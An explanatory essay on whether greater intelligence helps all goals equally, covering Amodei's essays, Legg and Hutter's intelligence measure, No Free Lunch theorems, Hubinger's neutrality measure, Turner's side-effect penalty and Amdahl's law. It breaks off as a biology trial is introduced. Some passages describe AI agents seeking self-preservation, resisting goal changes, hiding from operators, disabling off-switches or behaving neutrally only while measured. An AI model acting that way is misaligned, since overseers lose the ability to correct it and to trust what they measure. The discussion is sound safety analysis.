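# Does greater intelligence help all goals equally, and when are goals zero-sum for capable agents?

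## What the question asks

Researchers who study artificial agents usually treat intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals. The first question is whether it follows that more intelligence helps every goal equally, so that smarter agents would improve at feeding the hungry, curing disease and waging war to the same degree. The second, which game theorists study, is when one agent can succeed only at another's expense. Both questions have become practical now that companies build AI systems that many people with very different aims can use.

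Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to help some goals far more than others. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) sketches the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and running in millions of copies. He guesses that such systems could make the most important discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of medical progress into five to ten. He is less sure about poverty. He thinks greater intelligence obviously helps a lot with developing technology, but economic development also has to overcome corruption, weak institutions and people's distrust of treatments that work. He is still fairly optimistic, because countries have gone from poor to rich before and good decisions clearly mattered.

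Amodei expects AI to have a structural tendency to improve health and reduce poverty, but he sees "no strong reason" to expect a similar tendency towards peace or democracy. Human conflict is adversarial, and AI can help both sides.

Amodei thinks intelligence can be quite useful to peacemakers. He mentions Srđa Popović, who helped to topple the Milošević government in Serbia, as someone whose skills seem to have high returns to intelligence, and he imagines an AI version of Popović in every dissident's pocket. But autocrats can also use AI to improve propaganda and surveillance. Progress on poverty lags behind medicine because human institutions slow it down however clever the planner is, while progress on peace lags because the opponent gets smarter at the same time.

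So a lot depends on who has the better AI. Amodei thinks AI might structurally favour democracy after all if democracies controlled the most powerful systems. This fits with his doubts about peace, because it depends on one side having more intelligence than the other. He ends more hopefully, suggesting that fairness and cooperation build on themselves in a way that destructive impulses often do not. He supports this idea with a science-fiction novel, a blog post and an appeal to shared intuitions, which seem much weaker support than he gives for his argument about adversaries.

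Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), keeps the contrast but is more pessimistic about the adversarial half. He now lists four uses of AI (autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic planning) that he worries "structurally tend to favor autocracies", though he grants that some have legitimate defensive uses. He argues that defences will improve too, but only for those with comparably powerful AI, so the outcome depends on the balance of power. Even a balance between states would leave each government free to repress a population that has no powerful AI of its own.

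The 2026 essay also complicates Amodei's view of health, because biology, the field where he expected the most good, is also the one where he most fears misuse. He argues that people with the skill to release a plague have rarely wanted to, and that AI could give that skill to people who do. Once released, a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to reach huge numbers of people quickly. Curing cancer and protecting a city from a deliberate epidemic are both medicine, but only the second has an opponent. So the line he drew in 2024 between medicine and politics is better drawn between goals that have an opponent and goals that do not.

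In the opening of *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei lists a "renaissance of democracy and freedom" alongside cures for most major diseases as something AI could bring about. Because he says only that AI could do this, the claim is compatible with the 2024 view, which never ruled the outcome out.

### Intelligence and the orthogonality thesis

The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This wording appears in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, and they develop the idea at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still discusses it as a candidate for a universal definition. Amodei uses the word similarly, to mean a general problem-solving capability that includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity,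 while noting that some researchers doubt it is a single thing.

Other definitions also require an intelligent agent to cope with limited knowledge and resources. Legg and Hutter consider a condition about resources either superfluous or wrong. Leaving it out lets us ask what an agent gains by getting smarter while its land, money and time stay the same.

Because the definition covers "a wide range of environments", it works like an average, which can rise even when performance in some environments doesn't improve. Suppose an agent achieves 40 per cent of what is possible in each of two equally weighted environments. If it improves to 80 per cent in one and stays at 40 in the other, its average rises from 40 to 60. The agent is now more intelligent under the definition, but no better at achieving goals in the second environment. Greater intelligence therefore helps with goals on the whole,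 by definition, but doesn't necessarily help with all of them equally.

The orthogonality thesis does not settle this question, though people sometimes cite it as if it did. Nick Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that, with some caveats, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent values for its own sake. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* likens the thesis to David Hume's view that reason and morality are independent, and proposes replacing "intelligence", which has too many connotations in ordinary use, with "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality". Christian Tarsney (2025) applies the thesis to AI in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, noting that great skill at reasoning from ends to means does not guarantee that an agent will care about human welfare or any other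 particular thing.

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that nearly every combination of an intelligence level *i* and a goal *g* describes a possible agent. Whether intelligence helps all goals equally is a separate question about *A*(*i*, *g*), the amount of goal *g* that an agent of intelligence *i* achieves. Equal help could mean, for instance, that raising *i* by one step adds the same amount to *A* whatever *g* is.

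Two equally intelligent agents might have different goals, one to prove theorems and the other to forecast the weather on a particular day next year. Weather is chaotic, so small measurement errors grow exponentially, and Amodei observes that even an enormous increase in computing power extends forecasts of such systems only a little. Both agents are possible at every level of intelligence, as the orthogonality thesis requires, but getting smarter helps the theorem-prover a lot and the forecaster hardly at all.

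Even if Bostrom were wrong and every sufficiently intelligent agent became benevolent, intelligence could still be as useful for cruelty as for kindness. There would just be no very intelligent agents left who wanted to be cruel. Anyone who cites the orthogonality thesis to show that AI will serve good and bad ends alike therefore needs a further premise about how much intelligence helps different goals, and separate evidence for it.

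### Three readings of "equally"

"Helps all goals equally" can mean that every goal gains the same absolute amount, that every goal gains in the same proportion, or that every agent keeps the same share of total influence over what happens. A small example shows how these meanings differ.

A relief agency wants to feed a town of 100 people, and a sect wants to build as many monuments as it can. One unit of resources feeds one person or builds one monument. The agency starts with 80 units and the sect with 20, so the agency feeds 80 people and the sect builds 20 monuments. Both then get smarter, which lets them acquire more resources. If influence means control of resources, the agency starts with 80 per cent of it. The table shows three possible outcomes.

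| What greater intelligence brings | People fed | Monuments built | Absolute gains | Proportional gains | Agency's share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both double their resources (160 and 40 units) | 80 → 100 | 20 → 40 | Equal (+20 each) | Unequal (25% and 100%) | Stays at 80% |
| Each gains 20 units (100 and 40 units) | 80 → 100 | 20 → 40 | Equal (+20 each) | Unequal (25% and 100%) | Falls to 71% |
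| The agency gains 80 units, the sect 5 (160 and 25 units) | 80 → 100 | 20 → 25 | Unequal (+20 and +5) | Equal (25% each) | Rises to 86% |

In the top two rows, the same number of people eat and the same number of monuments go up, but the agency keeps its share of influence in one row and loses some of it in the other. The difference is the 60 spare units that the agency holds after doubling and has no use for, because the town has only 100 people to feed. This surplus doesn't affect the agency's goal today, but it could matter a great deal if the sect later tried to take the town's farmland.

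Each reading also has its own measurement problem. Comparing absolute gains requires a common scale, and it isn't obvious how to measure a meal and a monument on the same one. Tarsney follows a standard convention and represents each agent's preferences by a utility function, which scores outcomes between 0 and 1. This provides a scale but doesn't prove that 0.1 for one agent matters as much as 0.1 for another. Proportional gains don't depend on the choice of unit, but they do depend on where zero is. A rise from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the score. Adding 0.5 to every score leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, but the same improvement then runs from 0.7 to 0.9, a gain of about 29 per cent. Shares of influence make sense only where the agents hold something comparable, such as money, land or computing power.

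Amodei's contrast between medicine and peace uses two readings of the question. He judges medicine by how much AI speeds it up, which is a proportional gain, but he judges peace by which side comes out ahead, which depends on shares of influence. AI could make diplomats and weapons designers ten times as productive, just as it does biologists, and he could still say that it gives peace no structural advantage. Switching readings is defensible because a tumour doesn't compete for influence. Amodei does expect fast-evolving diseases, such as drug-resistant hospital strains, to be especially stubborn, but bacteria adapt by evolution, and a better AI model doesn't speed that up.

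### When goals conflict

Game theorists call an interaction zero-sum, or constant-sum, when the players' payoffs, suitably scaled, add up to the same total in every outcome. In chess, the usual example, whatever improves White's result worsens Black's by the same amount. This definition is stricter than the everyday use of "zero-sum."

A resource is rival if one agent's use of it leaves less for others. Land is rival because a field under a monument can't grow wheat, but a theorem isn't, because any number of agents can use it at once. Rivalry over a resource does not by itself make the agents' goals zero-sum. If the relief agency needs only 50 of 100 fields, giving it the other 50 would greatly set back the sect's goal without helping the agency's, so the total of their payoffs depends on how they divide the land.

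Instrumental convergence is the claim that some means are useful for a very wide range of final goals. Bostrom presented it alongside the orthogonality thesis and concluded that sufficiently intelligent agents with quite different final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. Tarsney's collected examples include staying alive, keeping one's goals from being altered, acquiring resources and information, and keeping options open. An agent that has been switched off cannot feed a town or build a monument. Whether power in general belongs on the list is disputed. Tarsney thinks the claim has at least some truth, but he also proves that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they offer.

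Instrumental convergence explains how agents with unrelated final goals can become competitors. Neither the agency nor the sect objects to the other's goal, but both want land. Convergence produces this kind of conflict only over rival means, where one agent's use leaves less for the other. Both also want better knowledge of soil and stone, but each can use what the other learns.

Knowing how evenly intelligence helps different goals is of little use for predicting outcomes unless one also knows whether the goals conflict. Suppose a public-health team prevents 100 infections a week and a saboteur causes 40, for a net benefit of 60. If greater intelligence adds 40 to each figure, the net benefit stays at 60, but if it doubles both figures, the net benefit rises to 120. Now suppose two sides with campaign strengths of 100 and 40 compete for a single seat, and each side's chance of winning equals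 its share of the total strength. Doubling both strengths leaves the stronger side's chance at 71 per cent, while adding 40 to each lowers it to 64 per cent. So even between direct opponents, whether equal help cancels out depends on whether it adds the same amount to each side or multiplies both by the same factor, and on how the contest turns effort into results.

If the saboteur were a stamp collector instead, they wouldn't need to cause any infections, however clever they became, and the health team could keep its whole gain. The collector could still buy the building the team wanted for its clinic, which would slightly reduce the team's gain. Most pairs of goals probably conflict in this partial way, over some of the means rather than the ends.

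## Measuring whether an optimiser favours some goals

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter turn their verbal definition of intelligence into a formula. Their agent takes actions and receives observations, along with a number called the reward, which tells it how well it is doing. The environment determines what earns a reward, so it includes the goal as well as the setting. Chess with a reward for winning and chess with a reward for losing are two different environments. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

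Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and Legg and Hutter only admit environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter halve the weight for every extra bit, which they justify with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data.

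Because of these weights, a small improvement in a simple environment can raise an agent's score more than a large improvement in a complex one. An environment that takes 3 bits to describe has a weight of 1/8, and one that takes 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. Improving by 0.1 in the first adds 0.0125 to an agent's score, while going from 0 to 0.9 in the second adds less than 0.001. This is why Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, gets a very low score despite its excellent chess. An agent's score could also rise while the agent got much worse at many complex goals.

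Greater intelligence does not help with some goals. Legg and Hutter describe a very complex environment that pays the maximum reward whatever the agent does. AIXI, a theoretical agent with the highest possible score on their measure of intelligence, does no better there than an agent that acts at random.

In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, intelligence is harmful. A questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" Each "yes" wins the note, so an intelligent player soon says yes every time. But in the 13th round, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A less intelligent player who failed to spot the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter accept this result because they think intelligence means choosing the actions most likely to succeed given what the agent knows, even if those actions sometimes fail.

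*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the breadth of this definition but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor used to justify the weights. It is also hard to build a test from the formula because no program can compute K exactly, as Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Even an exact score with uncontroversial weights would be an average, so it couldn't show how evenly an agent's abilities are spread.

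### No free lunch

The questioner with the gun punishes a sensible inference. Wolpert and Macready (1997) proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that if every possible objective counts equally, cases like this exactly cancel the cases where sensible inference helps.

"No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization" studies algorithms that search a finite set of options for a good one. The algorithm tries an option, learns its value and uses the results so far to choose the next. It has no information about why an option has its value. An objective is any assignment of values to the options. Averaged over all objectives, any two algorithms perform equally well after trying the same number of different options, on any measure that depends only on the values they have found.

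Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* lists the 16 possible objectives that assign 0 or 1 to each of four options. Suppose an algorithm is looking for a 1 and tries a new option each time. Its first try succeeds on 8 of the 16 objectives. Its second succeeds on 4 of the remaining 8, whichever option it picks, because a 0 on one option gives no information about the others. The third try succeeds on 2 more and the fourth on 1 more, which leaves only the objective with no 1 anywhere. Every such algorithm therefore has 8, 12, 14 and 15 successes after one, two, three and four tries, however cleverly it chooses the order.

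An algorithm that always moves uphill is no better at finding high values, averaged over all possible problems, than one that always moves downhill. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives the example of two scientists who test the same prediction methods on the same data. One then trusts the method that did best, and the other trusts the method that did worst. Their predictions for new cases are equally good when averaged over all the patterns that could lie behind the data.

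It also follows that no search method can beat random search by the same amount on every objective. A method's gains and losses relative to random search add up to zero across all objectives, so a method that does better on some objectives must do worse on others.

Intelligence is still useful, because some objectives come up more often than others. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) treats drug design as a search for the mix of chemicals that gives patients the best chance of recovery. Similar chemicals often have similar effects, so a chemist can learn something about untested mixtures from a failed one. With a typical objective from Wolpert and Macready's average, she would learn nothing about them from the failure. *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019) similarly notes that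 the set of all possible functions contains many "unnatural" ones that would never arise in real problems.

Igel and Toussaint show that all algorithms tie on a set of equally likely objectives if and only if shuffling the values among the options always produces an objective in the set. By their formula, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of their 16 objectives meet this condition. Real problems usually don't meet it because neighbouring options tend to have similar values, and shuffling would put very different values side by side.

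Wolpert uses the uniform average only as a tool, and doesn't claim that all objectives are equally likely in the real world. But he warns that an uneven distribution doesn't by itself tell us which algorithm to use. An algorithm's expected performance is the average of its performance on each objective, weighted by that objective's probability. It therefore depends on how well the algorithm matches the world, and anyone who prefers one algorithm needs a reason to think it matches. Past success can't fully settle this, because trusting methods that have worked before is itself a method whose match to the world is in question.

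Everitt and colleagues replaced the uniform average with a weighting like Legg and Hutter's, in which simpler objectives count for more. Some algorithms then beat others, but the advantage is limited because simple objectives can still be hard. Suppose one option out of about a million is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. Specifying the valuable option takes only about 20 bits, but if it is equally likely to be any of them, every algorithm needs about half a million tries on average to find it. Objectives like this get enough weight that every algorithm's expected search time grows in proportion to the number of options. Everitt and colleagues caution against reading too much into this, because the constant of proportionality could be as small as 2^(−100), so algorithms could still differ greatly in practice.

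### Hubinger's neutrality measure

No useful search method can be even-handed about every possible goal, so a test of even-handedness has to specify which goals it covers. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed such a test in 2019. He worried that an AI system serving people with different values might serve some values better than others, especially those that are easy to specify, and so shift influence towards those values. He also hoped that an even-handed system would make strategy-stealing possible, meaning that people could copy a rival's way of gaining influence and use it for their own goals.

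Hubinger calls an optimiser value-neutral if giving it to every goal in some set doesn't advantage any of those goals over the others. His formula is

neutrality(f, Y) = stdev { V_y(f(y)) − V_y(no-op) : y ∈ Y }.

Y is the set of goals and y is one of them. The optimiser f takes a goal y and returns a policy f(y), which is a rule for what to do in each situation. V_y(f(y)) is the policy's expected value as judged by goal y, with later value counting for less. V_y(no-op) is the value if the agent does nothing, so subtracting it gives the goal's gain from the optimiser. The standard deviation measures how widely these gains spread around their average. A neutral optimiser scores 0, so a higher "neutrality" score indicates a less neutral optimiser.

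Two optimisers can have similar mean gains even when only one of them favours some goals. Suppose both work on four goals: proving theorems, designing batteries, settling a border dispute and forecasting the weather on a particular day next year. The first adds 0.4 to each, so its mean gain is 0.4 and its deviation is 0. The second adds 0.7 to theorems, 0.6 to batteries, 0.1 to the border dispute and nothing to the forecast. Its mean gain is 0.35, and the four gains differ from that mean by 0.35, 0.25, −0.25 and −0.35. The average of the squared differences is 0.0925, and the deviation is the square root of that, about 0.30.

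Hubinger adapted his formula from attainable utility preservation, a method that Alex Turner and colleagues devised to stop AI agents from causing side effects. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, describes an agent with one main task and a list of auxiliary goals. For each action *a* available in a state *s*, the method calculates

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, no-op)|, summed over the auxiliary goals i.

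Q_i(s, a) is the most value the agent could still achieve for auxiliary goal i after taking action a, and Q_i(s, no-op) is the most it could achieve after doing nothing for one step. Breaking a vase, for instance, lowers Q_i(s, a) for every goal that involves the vase. The method divides the penalty by a scaling term, multiplies it by λ, which sets how cautious the agent is, and subtracts the result from the agent's reward for its main task.

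The penalty counts increases as well as decreases because Turner wants to discourage behaviour such as hiding from operators to avoid being switched off, which preserves an agent's ability to pursue almost any goal. Hubinger originally took absolute values too. He dropped them when Turner pointed out that, with them, an optimiser that helped two goals and harmed two others by the same amount would look perfectly neutral.

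The table uses the same sets of numbers to calculate Hubinger's measure, where they represent gains from an optimiser, and Turner's penalty before scaling, where they represent changes in attainable value.

| Change for each of the four goals | Mean | Hubinger's deviation | Turner's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 0.7, 0.6, 0.1, 0 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.4 |
| 0.4, 0.4, −0.4, −0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
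| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Turner's penalty is higher for the even gains than for the lopsided ones, because it measures the size of the changes rather than how evenly they are spread. Hubinger's measure gives a perfect score to an optimiser that does nothing for anyone, so it is informative only alongside the mean gain.

The two formulas also apply to different situations. Turner's measures how an action that an agent takes for its main task affects its ability to pursue other goals later, while Hubinger's measures how well the optimiser would achieve each goal if it were given that goal.

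Turner tested his method in five small grid worlds. In one, the agent had to reach a square without pushing a crate into a corner where it would be stuck permanently, and in another it had to avoid disabling its own off-switch. The full version of the method got the best outcome in all five, even with randomly generated auxiliary goals. In tests of a simpler version, as few as five random goals were enough. Turner takes this as a sign that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are correlated. These were toy worlds, though, and correlated abilities needn't change by the same amount.

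### Units and the choice of goals

Hubinger describes neutrality as leaving the distribution of resources or utility among goals unchanged, but his formula tests for equal absolute gains. As with the relief agency and the sect, these two criteria give different results whenever goals start from unequal positions, which they nearly always do. If one goal doubled from 0.4 and another from 0.1, their shares would stay the same, but the deviation in their gains would be 0.15.

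Like any comparison of absolute gains, the measure also needs a common scale, and Hubinger simply assumes one. If someone scores one of the four goals from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1, a gain of 0.4 becomes a gain of 4, and the neutral optimiser's deviation rises from 0 to about 1.56.

The 0-to-1 convention that Tarsney follows avoids this, but it makes modest goals appear to gain more from the same resources. The resources that take "feed this town" from 0 to 1 might hardly raise the score for "cover the planet with monuments". Turner's penalty has a similar problem, and his scaling term solves part of it by dividing the penalty by the total auxiliary value the agent could attain after doing nothing. The result then stays the same if every goal's scores are multiplied by ten, but it still changes if only one goal's scores are, because that goal comes to dominate both the penalty and the total.

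The result also depends on which goals go into Y. If Y contains only theorems and batteries, the lopsided optimiser has a deviation of 0.05 and looks almost neutral. Adding the border dispute and the weather forecast raises the deviation to 0.30. A company that wanted a good score for its AI system could leave out the goals that the system neglects. Hubinger wanted Y to include all the values people care about, but nobody has such a list, and he suggested future work on removing the need for one.

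### Impossible and intractable goals

One critic of Hubinger's proposal pointed out that optimisation can advance some goals, such as making more paperclips, but not impossible ones, such as making more perpetual motion machines. Adding perpetual motion to the four goals that each gained 0.4 raises the deviation from 0 to 0.16, although the optimiser hasn't changed. An optimiser that most people would call neutral therefore looks biased if Y contains enough impossible goals.

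The same issue comes up in discussions of orthogonality. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, edited by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, sums up the thesis as "Goal-directed agents are as tractable as their goals." The strong form of the thesis is that pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve it. Making paperclips is easy enough to plan for, but making the number of apples on a table both even and odd is impossible because the goal contradicts itself.

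A third example from the entry involves SHA512, a standard function that scrambles any data into a fixed-length number. The goal is to make the function return 0 for the quantum state of the universe as often as possible. This goal is consistent, but nobody would know how to pursue it, even for an enormous payment. As in the search for one valuable option among a million, a near miss gives no hint about where to look next.

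Yudkowsky's test is to ask how well a very capable agent would do if aliens paid it handsomely to pursue the goal. An agent that wanted the same thing for its own sake should be able to do at least as well. Hubinger's critic thought some kind of normalisation might repair Hubinger's measure, and Yudkowsky's test suggests one. We could divide each gain by the most that any agent could gain on that goal. Suppose the maximum gains are 0.875 for theorems, 0.75 for batteries, 0.125 for the border dispute and nothing for the weather. If we leave out the weather, the lopsided optimiser achieves 80 per cent of what is possible on each goal, so its adjusted deviation is 0.

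On these numbers, the optimiser favours none of the goals, which differ in how much any agent could advance them. The adjusted figure better shows whether someone has built a biased optimiser, but the original figure of 0.30 is more useful for predicting the effects of using it, because work on theorems and batteries will still progress much faster than work on the border dispute. The adjustment also requires knowing the most that any agent could achieve, which is rarely possible for goals as complicated as settling a border dispute.

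### Separating the optimiser from its goal

Hubinger's larger plan was to split an AI system into an optimiser and an objective, so that researchers could check that the optimiser was neutral and the objective was acceptable. One critic doubted that real systems would split so cleanly, and wasn't sure that value-neutral optimisation made sense independently of the agent's environment.

Wolpert's result gives some support to the doubt about the environment. If an algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it is given, then whether it is neutral between goals can't depend on the algorithm alone. An optimiser that relies on similar options having similar values will favour goals for which that is true, and which goals those are depends on the world.

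Another critic suggested that a system built around one goal might learn only what matters for that goal, so its optimiser would be incomplete for other goals. A system trained to design batteries, for instance, may learn a lot of chemistry and nothing about the history of a disputed border.

Hubinger agreed that some optimisation procedures work better for some values than for others, but he didn't think the problem was that bad. He had in mind procedures that predict which action will produce the most value and then take it. He contrasted this with training a new agent by rewarding it and then relying on that agent, which might favour simple stand-ins for what people want.

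Arbital gives AIXI-tl, a version of AIXI with limited computing resources, as an example of a design that is clearly not neutral between goals. AIXI-tl can only pursue goals about its own sensory input, such as a reward signal, and would be hard to adapt to the goal of creating huge diamonds in the outside world. This is consistent with the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that some possible agent could pursue that goal.

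A system with its own goals might also behave neutrally only while researchers were measuring it. Hubinger replied that his measure applies to the system's internal algorithm rather than its outputs, but he conceded that a system that plans ahead could still cheat. He had not yet tried the measure on a trained system. He also noted that it requires estimating how whole policies would perform in the situations they will meet in deployment, which researchers can't sample in advance.

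## Why intelligence speeds up some goals more than others

Hubinger's formula measures how unevenly an optimiser helps different goals, but it doesn't explain why. Much of the reason is probably that goals differ in what they need besides intelligence. Amodei makes this point using the economic idea of marginal returns, meaning the benefit of adding one more unit of something. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so hiring more pilots does little good once it has run out of planes. Amodei thinks we should ask about returns to intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon.

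Planes and pilots are complements because having more of one makes the other more useful. If AI makes intelligence plentiful, a project's pace will depend on whichever complement to intelligence is still scarce. Even if two goals need the same amount of thought, a smarter agent can speed up one that needs only pencil and paper far more than one that also needs ten years of experiments.

### Amodei's five limiting factors

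Amodei's list of limits, which he calls a guess, starts with the speed of the outside world. Growing cells may take days or weeks, and studies of long-term effects in people can take decades. Experiments often must run one after another because each builds on the last. A project such as curing cancer may therefore have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can reduce.

Some problems also need data that nobody has. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories, but their accelerators produce too little data to choose between them. Amodei doubts that superintelligent physicists would do drastically better, except perhaps by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

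His third factor is intrinsic complexity, and his example is the three-body problem, which involves predicting how three objects will move under each other's gravity. The motion is chaotic, like the weather. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, measuring the starting positions 1,000 times more accurately extends the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another thousandfold improvement adds another ten days.

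Constraints from humans include laws, habits and the behaviour of governments. Nuclear power and supersonic flight both work, but Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears have greatly reduced their impact. He assumes that the AI wants to obey the law and avoid harming people. An agent that didn't care about either could skip the legal requirements for a clinical trial, although people would presumably try to stop it. These constraints may therefore slow well-behaved agents more than badly behaved ones, even when they have the same goal.

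Physical laws set the hardest limits. Nothing travels faster than light, so an agent that wants a reply from a planet 10 light years away must wait at least 20 years, however intelligent it is. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, which limits how densely anyone can pack computation.

Amodei also suggests how to recognise goals with high returns to intelligence. He argues that a small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries could have come years earlier. Scientists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Successful projects have also often been cheap, so a lack of money probably didn't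 hold them back.

These signs are suggestive, but each has another possible explanation. Researchers who make several discoveries may have better laboratories as well as better ideas, and a connection that looks obvious in hindsight may have been one of thousands that looked equally promising at the time. Still, if the necessary tools really did exist earlier, the CRISPR example is hard to explain except by a shortage of insight.

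### How much a fixed delay matters

Suppose a cure takes ten years to develop, with two years of thinking and eight years of trials. If AI makes the thinking 100 times faster, those two years shrink to about a week. The whole project still takes just over eight years, so it is only about 1.25 times as fast. Even infinitely fast thinking would hardly improve on this, because the eight years of trials would remain.

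A mathematical proof might also need ten years, with all but one day spent thinking. If thinking becomes 100 times faster, the proof takes about 0.103 years, or five and a half weeks, so it is finished about 97 times faster.

Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. If thinking takes up a fraction *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

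The cure has *p* = 0.2, so its speed-up cannot exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25. This limit is much higher if intelligence can also shorten the trials.

| Project | Thinking (years) | Everything else (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cure, thinking 100 times faster | 0.02 | 8 | 8.02 | 1.25 |
| Cure, trials also halved | 0.02 | 4 | 4.02 | 2.5 |
| Cure, trials cut to one year | 0.02 | 1 | 1.02 | 9.8 |
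| Proof, thinking 100 times faster | 0.10 | 0.003 | 0.103 | 97 |

Amodei thinks intelligence could greatly shorten clinical trials. In his view, trials are slow partly because of bureaucracy but largely because most new drugs barely work, and it takes a huge study to distinguish a small benefit from chance. As a rule of thumb, a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. He expects a drug that works very well to take about a year from start to finish.

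The scenario in the one-year row is therefore possible for some diseases, but only if AI finds much better drugs and regulators respond quickly. It would be harder to achieve for an anti-ageing drug, which takes decades to show its full effect. Amodei suggests researchers would need a biological marker that reliably shows early on whether such a drug is working.

Better judgement can also save time by reducing the number of attempts, even if each trial takes just as long. If researchers usually need three attempts in a row, each with two years of thinking and eight of trials, they spend 30 years on a cure. An AI that succeeded on its first attempt, with 0.02 years of thinking and eight of trials, would need 8.02 years, which is 3.7 times as fast.

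Many discoveries don't depend on each other, so AI could work on them simultaneously and make more of them in a given period, but each still needs its own experiments. Ten teams working in parallel could produce ten cures in eight years, but none would arrive any sooner. This is why Amodei can be open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years while being very sceptical about 100 years of progress in one.

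The speed-up also depends on what counts as achieving the goal. If a cure takes another ten years to reach most patients, the original project lasts 20 years. Cutting the thinking to a week and the trials to one year shortens it to 11.02 years, a speed-up of only 1.8 times. The same cuts speed up the goal of developing a cure far more than the goal of curing most patients.

### Weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links." He points out that a desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but we are not 100 million times more productive. Computers can invert a matrix extremely quickly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

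Amdahl's law assumes that doing more of one stage of a project can't make up for doing less of another. Economists allow for some substitution between inputs and measure how easy it is with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of zero means the inputs only work in fixed proportions, as with planes and pilots. Higher values mean one input can more easily make up for a shortage of the other.

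A simple formula shows why this matters. Let C be the amount of code that programmers and their AI tools write and H the human effort that goes into reviewing and releasing it, with both starting at 1. If the two inputs count equally and the elasticity is 0.25, output is

Y = (½ C^(−3) + ½ H^(−3))^(−1/3).

Doubling C raises output by 21 per cent, but making C infinite raises it by only 26 per cent, because H stays fixed. Output has a ceiling like this whenever the elasticity is below 1. If the elasticity is 1 or more, enough intelligence could in principle make up for a shortage of anything else.

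Jones adds that weak links may speed up the risks of AI even as they slow its benefits. If a system needs every link to work, improving it requires strengthening all the weak links, while breaking any one link is enough to damage it. His example is an AI that is superhuman at software engineering and helps someone hack the financial system.

### Evidence from software

The value of 0.25 comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), which used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types, to agents that complete whole tasks on their own.

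The gains shrank as the measure got closer to a finished product. Developers who used every type of tool wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, made 180 per cent more commits (saved sets of related changes) and worked on 50 per cent more projects, but they released only 30 per cent more software. Demirer and colleagues think this is probably because people still had to review the code and manage the releases.

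The same study also covered four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps appeared faster in most of them, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any. The extra apps may have been poor, or users may need time to find them; the data don't show which. In either case, faster coding doesn't give users more time to try new apps.

The study wasn't randomised, so developers might have adopted AI just as they were about to get busier. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks and by checking that tools without AI didn't produce similar effects. They couldn't measure quality directly, so if AI made each release much better, the 30 per cent figure understates the benefit. They also warn that the numbers may not apply outside software, the field where AI is most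 advanced. Bottlenecks could easily be worse in fields like biology, where researchers often can't test an idea in seconds as programmers can.

### Evidence from laboratories and clinics

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on a series of biology tasks for eight weeks. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025. Models like these had outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge.

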